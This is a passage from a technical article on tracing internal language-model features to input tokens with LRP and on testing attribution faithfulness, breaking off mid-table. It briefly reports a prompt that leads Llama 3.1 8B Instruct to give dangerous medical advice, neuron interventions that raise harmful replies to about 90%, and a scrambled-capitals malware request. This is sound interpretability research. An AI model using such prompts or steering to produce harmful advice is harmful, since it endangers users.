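The encoder's bias is a constant, so no token gets credit for it. Apart from the model's own biases, the token scores add up to $w_{\text{enc},k} \cdot h_t$, not to the latent's value. With a bias of −1 instead of −2.5, the latent in the example has a value of 1, but the scores for "river" and "bank" still add up to 2.

The bias also affects removal tests. Removing either token now lowers the latent's value from 1 to zero, so the two look equally important. But removing "river" lowers the pre-activation by 1.5, while removing "bank" lowers it by 1.0. Because the threshold hides this difference, a comparison between LRP scores and removal effects should use the pre-activation.

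Subtracting a mean activation from $h_t$ only shifts the starting value by a constant, so every token keeps its LRP score. An analyst who wants to know why the feature is higher than usual has to bring the baseline down to the inputs, for instance by measuring each embedding from an average embedding $\bar{x}$:

$$R_j = (x_j^0 - \bar{x}) \cdot \delta_j$$

where $\delta_j$ is the modified gradient at token $j$. Under value-only LRP, the gradients in the toy model are (0.25, 0) for the start token, (0.75, 0) for "river" and (0, 1) for "bank". With an average embedding of (0.4, 0.1), the scores become −0.1, 1.2 and 0.4. They add up to 1.5, because three average tokens would give the feature a value of 0.5 under the same attention weights. The start token's score is negative because it supplies less than an average token in its place would.

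### Layer and position

A probe may be most accurate at a later layer than the one where the model computes the concept, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* therefore starts the backward pass at the "belief point", the layer where the probe's average score on positive examples rises most steeply. In Gemma-2-2B, the belief point for toxicity was layer 22, yet the two features that best predicted the probe's score were in the first layer. They responded to insults about people's intelligence and to slurs. The steep rise may therefore come long after the model has detected the evidence, so the starting layer is a poor guide to which layers will receive the most attribution.

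To find what triggered a feature, it is natural to start the backward pass at the position where the feature peaks. The last token of the prompt suits questions about the reply, since the model can use the whole prompt there. The last token is also safer for a probe trained on last-token activations, like those in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, because the probe's score may mean something else at other positions.

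A sum over positions, $\sum_t v \cdot h_t$, also takes only one backward pass, starting with a gradient of $v$ at every position. The result is the sum of the heatmaps for the individual positions, which favours early tokens. In a text of 100 tokens, the first can contribute to the feature at all 100 positions, while the last can contribute only at its own. The very large activations that many models have at the first position strengthen this bias, because that position can attend only to itself and all the relevance that starts there stays on the first token.

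Summing over a short span avoids most of the problem. For example, an auditor might sum over only the words in which an agent decides to delete a file. For an SAE latent, the sum should include only the positions where the latent is active, or pre-activations from the rest of the text will outweigh those at the active positions.

In a causal language model, tokens after $t$ always score exactly zero because attention never uses later positions. These zeros contain no information about the text, so a researcher should leave those tokens out of averages and rankings. Models in the BERT family attend in both directions, so later tokens can have nonzero scores.

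### Contrasts between features or prompts

Two related features often draw on the same tokens. Tracing their difference, $(v_1 - v_2) \cdot h_t$, cancels the contributions they share. The backward pass is linear in its starting gradient, so each token's score is exactly its score for the first feature minus its score for the second. Suppose a feature for the financial sense of "bank" has a value of 0.5 in the toy model, all of it from the word's own embedding. Tracing the river sense minus the financial sense then gives 1.5 to "river" and 0 to "bank", which contributes equally to both senses. The two vectors need comparable scales, or the larger one will dominate the result.

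A contrast between two features can also hide an input the analyst wanted to see. If one instruction made a deception feature and a fiction feature equally active, that instruction would not show up in the difference between them.

To contrast two prompts, the analyst traces the same feature in two texts whose tokens line up and subtracts the scores position by position. The encoder's bias cancels, but the scores of shared tokens may not, because attention weights and normalisation factors can differ between the runs. If a neutral word with an embedding of zero replaces "river", the feature's value falls to 0.5, all of it from "bank". Under value-only LRP, the difference is 1.5 for "river" and 0 for "bank". Under AttnLRP, the differences are 0.85 and 0.10, and the 0.10 comes from the role of "bank" in directing attention to "river".

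Relevance patching (RelP) offers a shortcut that needs only one backward pass. It multiplies the difference between the two prompts' activations by the LRP gradient from one of them:

$$R_j = (x_j^{A} - x_j^{B}) \cdot \delta_j^{A}$$

This gives every unchanged token a score of exactly zero at the embeddings, so it suits a pair of prompts that differ in a single digit, such as the safe and dangerous Tylenol doses. But it can't show that an unchanged token played a different role in the two prompts.

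### Pseudocode and negative scores

```
E = embeddings(tokens)                 # track gradients for E
h = run layers 1 to L on E             # with the LRP replacements

# Choose one starting value
s = v . h[t]                           # direction
s = w . h[t] + b                       # probe logit
s = w_enc[k] . h[t] + b_enc[k]         # SAE latent before its threshold
s = (v1 - v2) . h[t]                   # contrast between two features
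s = sum over t in span of v . h[t]     # several positions

backpropagate from s with a starting gradient of 1
for each token j:
    score[j] = (E[j] - baseline) . gradient(E)[j]   # baseline is usually 0

# Checks
score[j] must be 0 for every j after t (or after the span)
with baseline 0, s - sum(score) is the share of biases and other constants
```

A negative score means the token lowered the starting value along the paths the rules follow. If the starting gradient is 1, this holds even when the starting value is negative.

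A token with a negative score lowers the feature's value, but it does not necessarily express the opposite concept. In "not feeling happy", the word "not" might score negatively for happiness even though it has nothing to do with sadness. For a difference-of-means direction, lowering the value moves the activation towards the other class of examples. An SAE latent has no opposite class, so a negative score means only that the token lowers the latent's value. In a contrast between two features, a token with a negative score favours the second feature, but it may still raise both.

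### Published systems that trace features to inputs

The published systems differ in where they start and how closely they follow LRP. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes an input attribution profile for each MLP neuron studied, with one score per input token. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces CircuitLens for transcoder features. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features can stand in for the MLP's computation.

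Ameisen and colleagues build attribution graphs from transcoders whose features can write to all later layers. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026) builds such graphs for a probe's score and calls the method Concept-Targeted Attribution. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* works with SAE latents in ModernBERT, a BERT-type model that the researchers fine-tuned to recognise Alzheimer's disease.

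| System | Starting value | Held fixed | Credit ends at | Relation to LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | an MLP neuron's activation | attention weights and other nonlinear factors | input tokens | value-only LRP |
| CircuitLens | a transcoder feature's pre-activation | attention weights | source positions of each head | one step of value-only LRP |
| Attribution graphs | a transcoder feature's pre-activation | attention weights, normalisation | earlier features, tokens, error terms | close relative |
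| Concept-Targeted Attribution | a linear probe's score | attention weights, normalisation | earlier features, tokens, error terms | close relative |
| Clinical framework | SAE latents, weighted by importance | only the importance weights | input embeddings | gradient method |

ADAG takes its backward pass from RelP and uses value-only LRP with the half rule. Arora and colleagues state the conservation property for output scores, and the same argument applies to a neuron.

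They exclude the start-of-text token, which receives most of the attribution in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This is reasonable because the first position attends only to itself, so its activations are the same in every text and its contribution resembles a bias. It isn't exactly a bias, because the attention weight on the start token varies from text to text. The exclusion also means that the remaining scores account, on average, for less than half of the attribution in those layers.

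CircuitLens applies the source-position split to each attention head at or before the feature's layer, with the feature's encoder vector in place of $v$. It does not repeat the split, so the credit stops at the positions the heads read from. It then keeps only the source tokens with unusually large contributions, masks the rest of the text, and passes the remaining pattern to another language model, which writes a description.

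In an attribution graph, a feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges, which come from the same or earlier token positions. Each edge's weight is the relevance that value-only LRP would assign if the backward pass stopped at MLP outputs. Each MLP output is attributed to the transcoder features that reproduce it, and these have their own incoming edges, so the graph shows intermediate steps that a token heatmap cannot.

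The drawback is that anything the transcoder fails to reproduce goes to an error node, and error nodes have no incoming edges. Ameisen and colleagues tested a malware request written in scrambled capitals, which the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal features back through them. LRP would not stop there, because it passes relevance through the model's original MLPs.

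As in the Aunt Sally example, fixed attention weights can hide the key step. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the correct year.

The clinical framework gives each latent $a_i$ an importance $\psi_i$ for the diagnosis and passes it back by the chain rule:

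$$\Phi_k = \sum_i \psi_i\, \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_{\text{input},k}}$$

This is the ordinary gradient of $\sum_i \psi_i a_i$ with the weights $\psi_i$ held fixed. It measures how sensitive the latents are to the input. It doesn't multiply that sensitivity by the input to get a contribution, and it doesn't include LRP's corrections for normalisation or attention.

The framework's published scores measure how sparse the explanations are and how much they change when the input changes slightly. For patients with Alzheimer's disease, using SAE latents barely changed the instability of a gradient-based method (5.63 with them, 5.61 without). Instability fell to 1.62 only when the researchers also trained a separate network to generate the explanations. Stable explanations can still credit the wrong tokens, so these figures don't show whether the framework finds what activated a latent.

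### Features that activation examples describe badly

Researchers usually label a feature from activation examples, which are the texts where it was most active, with each token coloured by the feature's value at that token. This is dot-product attribution repeated over many texts, so it also misses the influence of earlier context. Arora and colleagues call this problem locality bias.

To measure how much neurons depend on distant text, researchers took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found the 20 texts that activated each one most strongly in either direction. They computed what share of the attribution went to nearby tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers, and later layers depended increasingly on more distant text. The texts were at most 128 tokens long, so the test could not detect dependence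 on anything further back.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues approached the same question by using the weights to find candidate tokens for each transcoder feature, then keeping those that activated the feature when run through the model. This gave descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Some of the remaining features may respond to single tokens that the search missed, but others clearly depend on context. Descriptions from activation examples also tended to be poor for the features where the search failed.

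One such feature, number 619 in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, is active on many nouns and names with no obvious common theme. CircuitLens traced its activity to earlier mentions of the same thing, or to words such as "the", "this", "former" and "latter". The feature seems to represent something the text has already mentioned. Activation examples could hardly show this, because the evidence is at positions other than the one where the feature is active.

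An automated judge gave CircuitLens descriptions drawn from 24 million tokens of text ratings that were competitive, on average, with those of activation-based descriptions drawn from 2.3 billion. CircuitLens also produced far fewer descriptions with very low clarity scores. These results can't be attributed to the tracing alone, because CircuitLens also groups similar texts before describing them.

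Activation examples can mislead even when the relevant tokens are close by. Ameisen and colleagues labelled one feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku as representing sums that end in 5, because the result in the examples always ended in 5. The feature actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The researchers found the mistake by plotting the feature's activity over all two-digit additions, but few concepts can be checked so exhaustively. For most features, researchers would have to check the label by tracing the feature back to the input.

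Probes carry a similar risk because they are named after their training labels. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, the most informative feature behind the sentiment probe appeared in 87 of 100 cases and was almost equally active on positive and negative reviews. It seems to detect film reviews. A feature behind the reasoning probe responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual" and appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and no factual-recall prompts. The probe may therefore rely partly on how the questions are phrased.

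The paper traces the plain difference-of-means direction but measures accuracy with a corrected version, so the accuracy figures don't apply exactly to the direction it traces.

Its ablations give a strong reason to start from the feature rather than the output. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that appeared only in the toxicity probe's graph cut the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those that appeared only in the next token's graph changed that token every time but left the probe's score at 101.8. A trace from the output would have missed much of what made toxicity detectable. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where removing the features that appeared only in the probe's graph lowered its score by less than a third and changed the next token in 25% of cases.

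Arora and colleagues used input profiles to study a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous medical advice. In the prompt, the user complains of "ridiculous" advice, mentions five leftover pills and is in a hurry. ADAG grouped the neurons by their input profiles and their effects on the output. One group responded to "pills" and steered the model towards safe answers, while another responded to "ridiculous" and steered it away from them.

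Without intervention, 28% of replies gave harmful advice. Switching off the "pills" group of neurons raised this to 88%, although 21% of replies were then incoherent. Doubling the "ridiculous" group raised it to 90%. These interventions confirm how the neurons affect the reply, but they do not test whether the words "pills" and "ridiculous" activated them. Testing that would require changing the words and measuring the neurons.

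## How to check whether a token attribution is faithful

Most faithfulness tests change or remove tokens and compare the measured effects with the attribution scores. Researchers developed these tests for model outputs, often those of image classifiers, so the tests need some adjustment for internal features.

### What to measure

Tests on language models usually measure the probability of the model's text. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), for example, uses the geometric mean of the model's probabilities for the tokens of its original answer. A test for a feature should measure the feature's value at the position where the backward pass started. For an SAE latent, this value should be the pre-activation on text $x$, written $z_t(x)$, because the threshold can hide differences between tokens.

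A test based on the model's output could reject a correct trace of a probe, because the features specific to that probe may not affect the output. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, removing the features specific to the toxicity probe never changed the next token.

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes one token at a time and records how far the feature's value falls:

$$\text{LOO}_j = z_t(x) - z_t(x_{\setminus j})$$

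Here $x_{\setminus j}$ is the text without token $j$. The researcher then correlates these effects with the attribution scores. You et al. use leave-one-out as their reference because it depends only on the function the network computes, not on how the network computes it.

A high correlation shows that the scores predict the effects of removing tokens one at a time, but not that they predict the effect of removing several at once. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. If the sizes of the scores matter, as they do for value-only LRP, the researcher should report the average error too.

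### What to put in the token's place

The formula does not define "without token $j$", and different ways of removing the token can give different answers. Deleting it shifts every later token one position earlier, so the researcher has to measure the feature at $t-1$ instead of $t$, and an attention head that always attends three tokens back may now attend to the wrong one.

Hiding the token with the attention mask keeps the other tokens in their positions, but the softmax then redistributes the hidden token's attention weight among them. In the toy example with "river" and "bank", hiding the start token raises the weight on "river" from 0.75 to 1, and the feature at "bank" rises from 2 to 2.5. Setting the start token's embedding to zero changes nothing because it was already zero.

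In a real model, a zero embedding keeps the token's position and its place in the softmax, but the model was never trained on such an embedding. A substitute word avoids this problem but adds content of its own. Suppose "stream" has the embedding (1.8, 0) in the toy model. Replacing "river" with "stream" lowers the feature by only 0.19, while a zero embedding lowers it by 1.5. This shows that the feature depends on having some word of this kind, but hardly on which one.

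One way to avoid relying on a single substitute is to average over many. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, do this for the probability of a response. They weight each alternative by how probable the model considers it given the text on both sides. Applied to a feature, the idea gives

$$\text{LOO}_j = z_t(x) - \sum_u P(u \mid x_{<j}, x_{>j})\; z_t(x_{j \to u})$$

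where $x_{j \to u}$ is the text with token $u$ at position $j$. A language model only gives the probability of a token from the text before it, so the weights come from Bayes' rule:

$$P(u \mid x_{<j}, x_{>j}) \propto P(u \mid x_{<j})\; P(x_{>j} \mid x_{<j}, u)$$

In practice, a researcher would use a small sample of likely alternatives, since the full sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The average can also understate how much the model relies on a predictable token. If the surrounding text makes the original token 95% certain, the alternatives share only 5% of the weight, so the measured effect is tiny.

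Unnatural inputs affect every removal test. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that, for images, a drop can come from the lost information or because what remains is unnatural. It proposes comparing the drop with one from random masking. Bau Lab describes another remedy from image research, which is to remove the high-scoring inputs from the training data and retrain the model. Retraining doesn't suit internal features, because the new model may have no matching latent, and its behaviour would not show which tokens the old model used.

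### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion curves test the ranking of the tokens as a whole. The researcher replaces the token with the highest score, then also the second highest, and so on, measuring the feature after each step. If the ranking is good, the value falls quickly. In the reverse order, with the least relevant tokens first, it should stay high for longer. The area between the two curves is

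$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n+1} \sum_{k=0}^{n} \left[ z_t\!\left(x^{(k)}_{\text{least first}}\right) - z_t\!\left(x^{(k)}_{\text{most first}}\right) \right]$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the text after $k$ of $n$ replacements. A larger area is better. Random orderings average exactly zero, because each ordering is as likely as its reverse.

To plot an insertion curve, the researcher starts with every token replaced and restores the originals one by one. Restoring the most relevant tokens first produces the same texts as deleting the least relevant first, in reverse order. Insertion therefore adds no information if the researcher has already run deletion in both orders.

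For the toy example, with zero embeddings as replacements, the curves are:

| Ranking | Value, most relevant first | Value, least relevant first | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| river, bank, start (LRP) | 2, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 1, 0 | 0.625 |
| bank, river, start (most recent first) | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0.5, 0 | 0.375 |
| bank, start, river | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 2, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | −0.25 |

Dot-product attribution gives "river" and the start token the same score of zero, so it could produce either of the last two rankings. Its average $\Delta$ is 0.06, much lower than the 0.375 for ranking tokens by how recent they are. Value-only LRP, AttnLRP and gradient × input give very different scores, but all three rank "river" first and "bank" second. They get the same $\Delta$ because the test depends only on the ranking.

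Removing tokens in both orders, most influential first and least influential first, makes the result less dependent on what replaces them. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, ranked attribution methods for image classifiers under 40 set-ups, which differed in what replaced the removed image patches, the number of patches and the model. Removing the most influential patches first gave 17 different rankings of the methods, and removing the least influential first gave 23. Measuring the area between the two curves, which combines both orders, gave 7, and the remaining disagreements were mostly among the weaker methods.

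The replacement can still favour one method. Blücher and colleagues found that Shapley values generally did best when the test used the same replacement as the attribution. LRP in effect compares each embedding with zero, so a test that sets embeddings to zero may give it an advantage. Such a test is worth repeating with real words as replacements.

Several published variants need care when the measured quantity is a feature:

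- *Tracing the Evidence* ranks tokens by the absolute size of their scores and does not let a deletion curve rise. Removing a token that suppresses a feature should raise the feature's value, so a feature test should rank by signed scores and keep the rises.
- *Noiser* (2025) reports the logarithm of a method's score divided by a random baseline's score. The area for a feature can be zero or negative, so subtracting the baseline is safer.
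- *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) labels a larger area under the most-relevant-first curve as better, the opposite of the convention here. Readers should check the direction before comparing figures across papers.

A steep early drop doesn't always mean an attribution is faithful. In an image experiment in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), integrated gradients had by far the steepest initial drop but then stagnated, apparently because its first removals produced inputs that fooled the classifier. Replacing the start token in a language model poses a similar risk. The token is often an attention sink, and replacing it could disrupt the whole computation, so it is better to leave it in place throughout.

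Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are simpler versions that remove tokens in a single step. Comprehensiveness measures the drop after removing a selected set of tokens, and sufficiency measures what remains when only that set is kept. They suit a claim such as "these five words activated the latent". *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) objects that both ignore differences in importance within the set. Soft versions instead remove part of each token's embedding, depending on its score. But the amount of information removed then depends on how each attribution method spreads its scores, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that this can make comparisons between methods unfair.

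### Redundant and interacting tokens

Suppose a text contains both "alone" and "by myself", and either is enough to give a sadness latent its full value of 2. Removing only one leaves the value at 2, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, even though removing both lowers the value by 2. When tokens instead work together, as "river" and "bank" do in the toy model, their individual effects add up to more than the feature's whole value.

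A third measurement shows which case applies. If $D_i$ and $D_j$ are the drops from removing each token alone and $D_{ij}$ is the drop from removing both, then

$$I_{ij} = D_i + D_j - D_{ij}$$

is negative for redundant tokens and positive for tokens that depend on each other. It is −2 for the two expressions of loneliness and $1.5 + 1.0 - 2 = 0.5$ for "river" and "bank". When it is far from zero, no single score per token can predict both the separate and the joint effects. A low correlation with leave-one-out may then reflect the text more than the attribution method.

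Testing every pair of tokens in a long text would take too many runs. Removing whole phrases or sentences is more practical, since repeated evidence is often within one passage. Deletion curves also detect redundancy, but only after the last redundant token is removed, so a method that ranks "alone" first and "by myself" fortieth gets little credit for ranking "alone" first.

### Correlation with activation patching

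Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from another text. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, define the effect of a component $n$ as

$$c(n) = \mathcal{L}\left(x^A \mid n \leftarrow n(x^B)\right) - \mathcal{L}(x^A)$$

averaged over pairs of prompts, where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the model's behaviour and the arrow means that the value from prompt $B$ overwrites the one in prompt $A$. They built 100 pairs from templates of the kind "Then, Anna and Tom went to the shop. Anna gave a drink to Tom." The second prompt swaps the roles of the two names and keeps every other token. They then computed the Pearson correlation between the measured effects and the estimates from relevance patching.

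For a feature, $\mathcal{L}$ becomes $z_t$, and $n$ can be the residual stream at position $j$ after any layer before the feature's layer. Patching can therefore check the middle of an LRP trace as well as its end. If the trace shows the content of "river" passing through a comma, patching the comma's activation at that layer should change the feature at "bank".

Patching compares each activation with the other prompt's rather than with zero, so relevance patching is the right version to test because its estimate matches the intervention. At the embeddings, the measured effect and the estimate are both zero for tokens that are the same in both prompts. Including these tokens can raise the correlation without providing evidence for the method, so the correlation should cover only positions where the two prompts' activations differ.

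A high correlation shows that the scores predict the effects of swapping one activation for another within these pairs. It doesn't test the scores for causes that both prompts share. Each patched run also combines activations from two prompts in a way that the model might never produce on its own.

### Planted evidence

A researcher can also write the text so that the cause is known in advance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), hide a sentence such as a password for an invented place inside a long irrelevant essay, and ask for the password at the end. They check that the model answers correctly, then compute the share of the attribution on the relevant parts of the prompt:

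$$\text{Hit Ratio} = \frac{\text{score of system prompt} + \text{score of secret} + \text{score of question}}{\text{total score}}$$

The baseline gives every token an equal score, so its hit ratio falls as the essay grows. If the relevant parts have 100 tokens, the ratio is 20% in a prompt of 500 tokens and 2.5% in one of 4,000. Anyone comparing hit ratios across lengths has to account for this.

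A more serious weakness for our purpose is that the formula counts the question, which comes last, as relevant. A method that gives all the credit to the final token therefore gets a perfect score without finding the secret. For a feature, the numerator should include only the scores on the planted passage. Signed scores can also push the ratio above 100%. If the passage's scores sum to +5 and the other tokens' scores sum to −4, the total is 1 and the ratio is 500%. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) defines the same kind of ratio for image regions, with the same problem. Using only the positive scores keeps the ratio between 0% and 100%.

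To test the sadness latent from Claude 3 Sonnet, we could put John's wish to be alone at the start, follow it with neutral text, and measure the latent at a final "John feels". Replacing the wish should switch the latent off, while replacing the neutral text should leave it nearly unchanged. A correct answer in the password test doesn't show that the neutral text has little effect. If replacing that text does change the latent, attributing some of the activation to it may be correct. The planted passage should also appear at different places in different texts, since position can matter. When Zhang and colleagues planted three contradictory passwords, the models consistently preferred the first one.

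A high share of attribution on the planted passage shows that the method can find an obvious, isolated cause. The test doesn't cover most real features, which draw on weaker evidence spread over several places.

### Randomised weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test in which the researcher keeps the text fixed and replaces the model's trained weights with random ones, in all layers at once, in one layer after another, or in a single layer. Attribution scores should change, because the model no longer computes the same thing. For tokens, a suitable measure of the change is the rank correlation between the scores before and after randomization, which *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists among the usual measures for images.

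A feature at layer $\ell$ depends only on the layers up to $\ell$, so randomising later layers must leave its attribution scores unchanged, which is a useful check of the code. Randomising every earlier layer may still leave some similarity to the original scores at position $t$, because the residual stream still carries that token's embedding to the feature.

A variant of this test for probes takes less compute. The researcher shuffles the training labels, retrains the probe and compares the new attributions with the original ones. If they hardly change, the highlighted words don't depend on what the probe learned.

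Passing these checks proves little, because randomly generated scores would pass too. A recency ranking correctly fails, because it never uses the weights. The result also depends on the data. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), rank correlations for an image model fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that guided backpropagation, known for failing the original test, passed on specially designed tasks.

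### Why conservation is not evidence of faithfulness

Token scores satisfy conservation if they add up to the feature's value, but they can still be wrong for every token. For example, we could rescale random numbers to the right total, or assign the whole value to the first token.

A successful conservation check gives no reason to prefer one ranking of the tokens over another, because conservation concerns only the sum of the token attributions. A researcher could remove any of the $2^n$ subsets of an $n$-token text, and each has its own effect on the feature. The sum corresponds at best to the effect of removing every token. Even then, it matches the measured effect only if the feature's value without any content equals the share assigned to biases and other constants.

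### A protocol for one SAE latent

To compare dot-product and LRP scores on a latent, the researcher first chooses a few hundred texts that were not used to label the latent. The texts should include weak as well as strong activations, because the strongest examples may be unusually simple. In each text, $t$ is the position where the latent's activation is highest.

This choice gives dot-product attribution an advantage because its highest score automatically goes to token $t$, which often has a large effect on its own position. A recency baseline also ranks $t$ first. The comparison therefore needs two runs, one with all tokens and one that leaves $t$ untouched and tests only the earlier context.

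```
for each text x:
    z(x) = w_enc . h[t] + b_enc         # before the threshold

    # Four sets of scores, for j = 1 to t
    dot[j]     = w_enc . h[j] + b_enc
    lrp[j]     = relevance of token j, starting from z(x)
    random[j]  = lrp scores in shuffled order, 20 shuffles
    recency[j] = 1 / (t - j + 1)

    for J in (all tokens except start, all except start and t):

        # Single replacements, with the positions kept
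        for j in J:
            effect[j] = z(x) - average of z over replacements at j
        for each method:
            record rank correlation of scores and effects over J

        # Cumulative replacements
        for each method:
            order J by signed score, highest first
            most  = average of z after 0, 1, ..., |J| replacements
            least = the same average for the reverse order
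            record least - most

repeat with a zero embedding, then with sampled real tokens
compare the methods text by text, and resample texts for error bars
```

The replacements must be the same for every method. All runs use the same latent, so the areas are in the same unit and need no further scaling. To test a displayed heatmap, a researcher should use the latent's values after the threshold in place of `dot`. Many of these values will be zero, so ties should be broken at random and the results averaged over several runs to avoid favoring any of them.

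Beating the random baseline shows only that the scores contain some information, which could be just that nearby tokens tend to matter more. Beating the recency baseline is stronger evidence that a method has identified particular tokens. If LRP does well when tokens are replaced with zero embeddings but badly when they are replaced with real words, its advantage may come from the choice of replacement. Reporting results separately by the distance between $t$ and the token with the largest measured effect also helps, because a good average can hide failures on distant context.

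The protocol ends with two checks. The first uses a few dozen texts with evidence planted at different distances to test whether the method can find evidence in earlier tokens at all. The second randomises the layers up to $\ell$ to test whether the method's scores depend on the trained model.

### Failing a causal test and answering another question

If dot-product attribution scores poorly in this protocol, its heatmap does not rank the causes of the latent's value at $t$. The individual numbers may still be correct. For example, the score of zero for "river" in the toy model accurately reflects where the feature is.

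To test a claim about which position holds a feature, the researcher instead removes the feature's direction from the activation at that position and measures the effect on later layers, as Tigges and colleagues did when they deleted sentiment at commas. LRP's token scores would fail this test in the toy model because they give most of the credit to "river", where the activation has no component along the feature's direction.

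The right test depends on what someone concludes from the scores. If an auditor concludes from a heatmap that certain words activated a deception latent, that is a causal claim, and a poor leave-one-out result counts directly against it. The same result is not an objection if the auditor only uses the heatmap to find the words on which the latent is active.

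## What the measurements show

A direct comparison of dot-product attribution with LRP has to trace a feature's value back to the input with both methods, then judge the scores with a removal or insertion test. One study has done this, on a vision transformer. The studies on language models measure related things, such as how well LRP explains next-token predictions or predicts the effect of patching a component.

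### Features in a vision transformer

A vision transformer splits an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens, except that every patch can attend to every other. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) trained an SAE on each layer of one such model, the CLIP ViT-L/14 image encoder, using 500 million patches from ImageNet-1K. Their method, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), passes relevance from a latent's activation back through the SAE's encoder and the transformer to the input patches. They compared it with activation maps, which score each patch by the latent's value at that patch and so correspond to dot-product attribution.

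In an insertion test, which adds patches to a blank image in ranked order, the latent's activation recovered much faster with CaFE's ranking than with the activation map's, across the layers. CaFE gave a modest improvement even for latents that are active where their concept appears. It worked best with AttnLRP, ahead of integrated gradients, plain gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from many partly masked inputs. The paper plots these results but doesn't state the areas under the curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

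Activation maps can miss the evidence that a latent responds to. In one image, a latent labelled "Despair" was most active on a patch of empty floor, but most of the relevance went to spilled pills elsewhere. Han and colleagues report that this latent is active only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together. Similarly, in the sadness example from Claude 3 Sonnet, the latent was active on the words "John feels", some distance from the evidence.

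The researchers inspected the first 100 latents in each layer and counted those whose most active patches didn't match the patches with high relevance. The few they found before layer 9 were active only at the class token, a special position that collects information about the whole image. The share of mismatched latents peaked at about 14% in layer 22.

That figure is a rough estimate. Fourteen out of 100 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 22%, and the researchers acknowledge that the inspection was subjective. They also used a Matryoshka SAE, which learns its most general concepts in the first part of the dictionary, so the first 100 latents are not a random sample. The count also depends on the relevance scores being correct, so it can't be used as evidence for them.

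The insertion test is better evidence, although Han and colleagues describe only one insertion order and one kind of replacement, a blank image. Blücher and colleagues' study suggests that other choices could change the ranking of the attribution methods. Those choices would be less likely to reverse a large gap between attribution and activation maps.

For language models, the result supports the general argument that where a feature activates is a poor guide to what caused it once attention has mixed information between positions. It doesn't show how large the difference would be in text. A language model passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, and a single word can matter more than a single image patch, since neighbouring patches often show parts of the same object. Han and colleagues leave text to future work.

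### No equivalent test for language-model features

A literature search found no equivalent for language models, though one may exist. Several studies trace an internal feature to tokens but do not test the scores by removing tokens.

Achtibat and colleagues traced neuron 3948 in layer 17 of Phi-1.5, a small language model. They collected the Wikipedia sentences that activated it most and used AttnLRP to highlight the relevant tokens, which were about cold temperatures. When they switched off this neuron and amplified a neuron for sweets, the model's completion of "Ice bears live in the" changed from the Arctic to a candy store. This confirms that the neurons affect the output, but it doesn't test whether the highlighted words activated them.

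An example from Kissane and colleagues shows that tracing through more than one layer can greatly change an attribution. They split the value of an attention-output latent at the end of "So Dave is a really good friend isn't" by source position. The word "is" received 0.52, "friend" 0.31 and "Dave" 0.11. Tracing the content at "is" further back led to a feature for "Dave", so the one-step split had credited "is" with information that came from the name. The largest part of the 0.52 was 0.13 from the SAE's reconstruction error, and no latent contributed more than 0.07. A trace through SAE latents would therefore lose much of the information here, as with the error nodes in attribution graphs.

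The *Monosemantic Attribution Framework* for Alzheimer's disease can't fill the gap either, since its published measures concern sparsity and stability.

*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a related technique that removes tokens but uses no attribution method. It starts from a text that strongly activates a latent, and deletes tokens or replaces them with padding as long as the latent keeps at least half of its activation. Compared with using unpruned texts, this finds more of the relevant examples but is less precise. The remaining tokens are together enough to activate the latent, so they could serve as a reference for LRP scores, though an imperfect one because pruning can remove redundant evidence.

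### Perturbation scores for model outputs

Most of the evidence for LRP in language models comes from using it to explain outputs. In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with other methods on Llama 2-7B as it classified film reviews and predicted the next word in Wikipedia text. They scored each method by the area between two curves, one for removing the least relevant tokens first and one for removing the most relevant first, so higher is better.

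| Method | Film reviews | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 |
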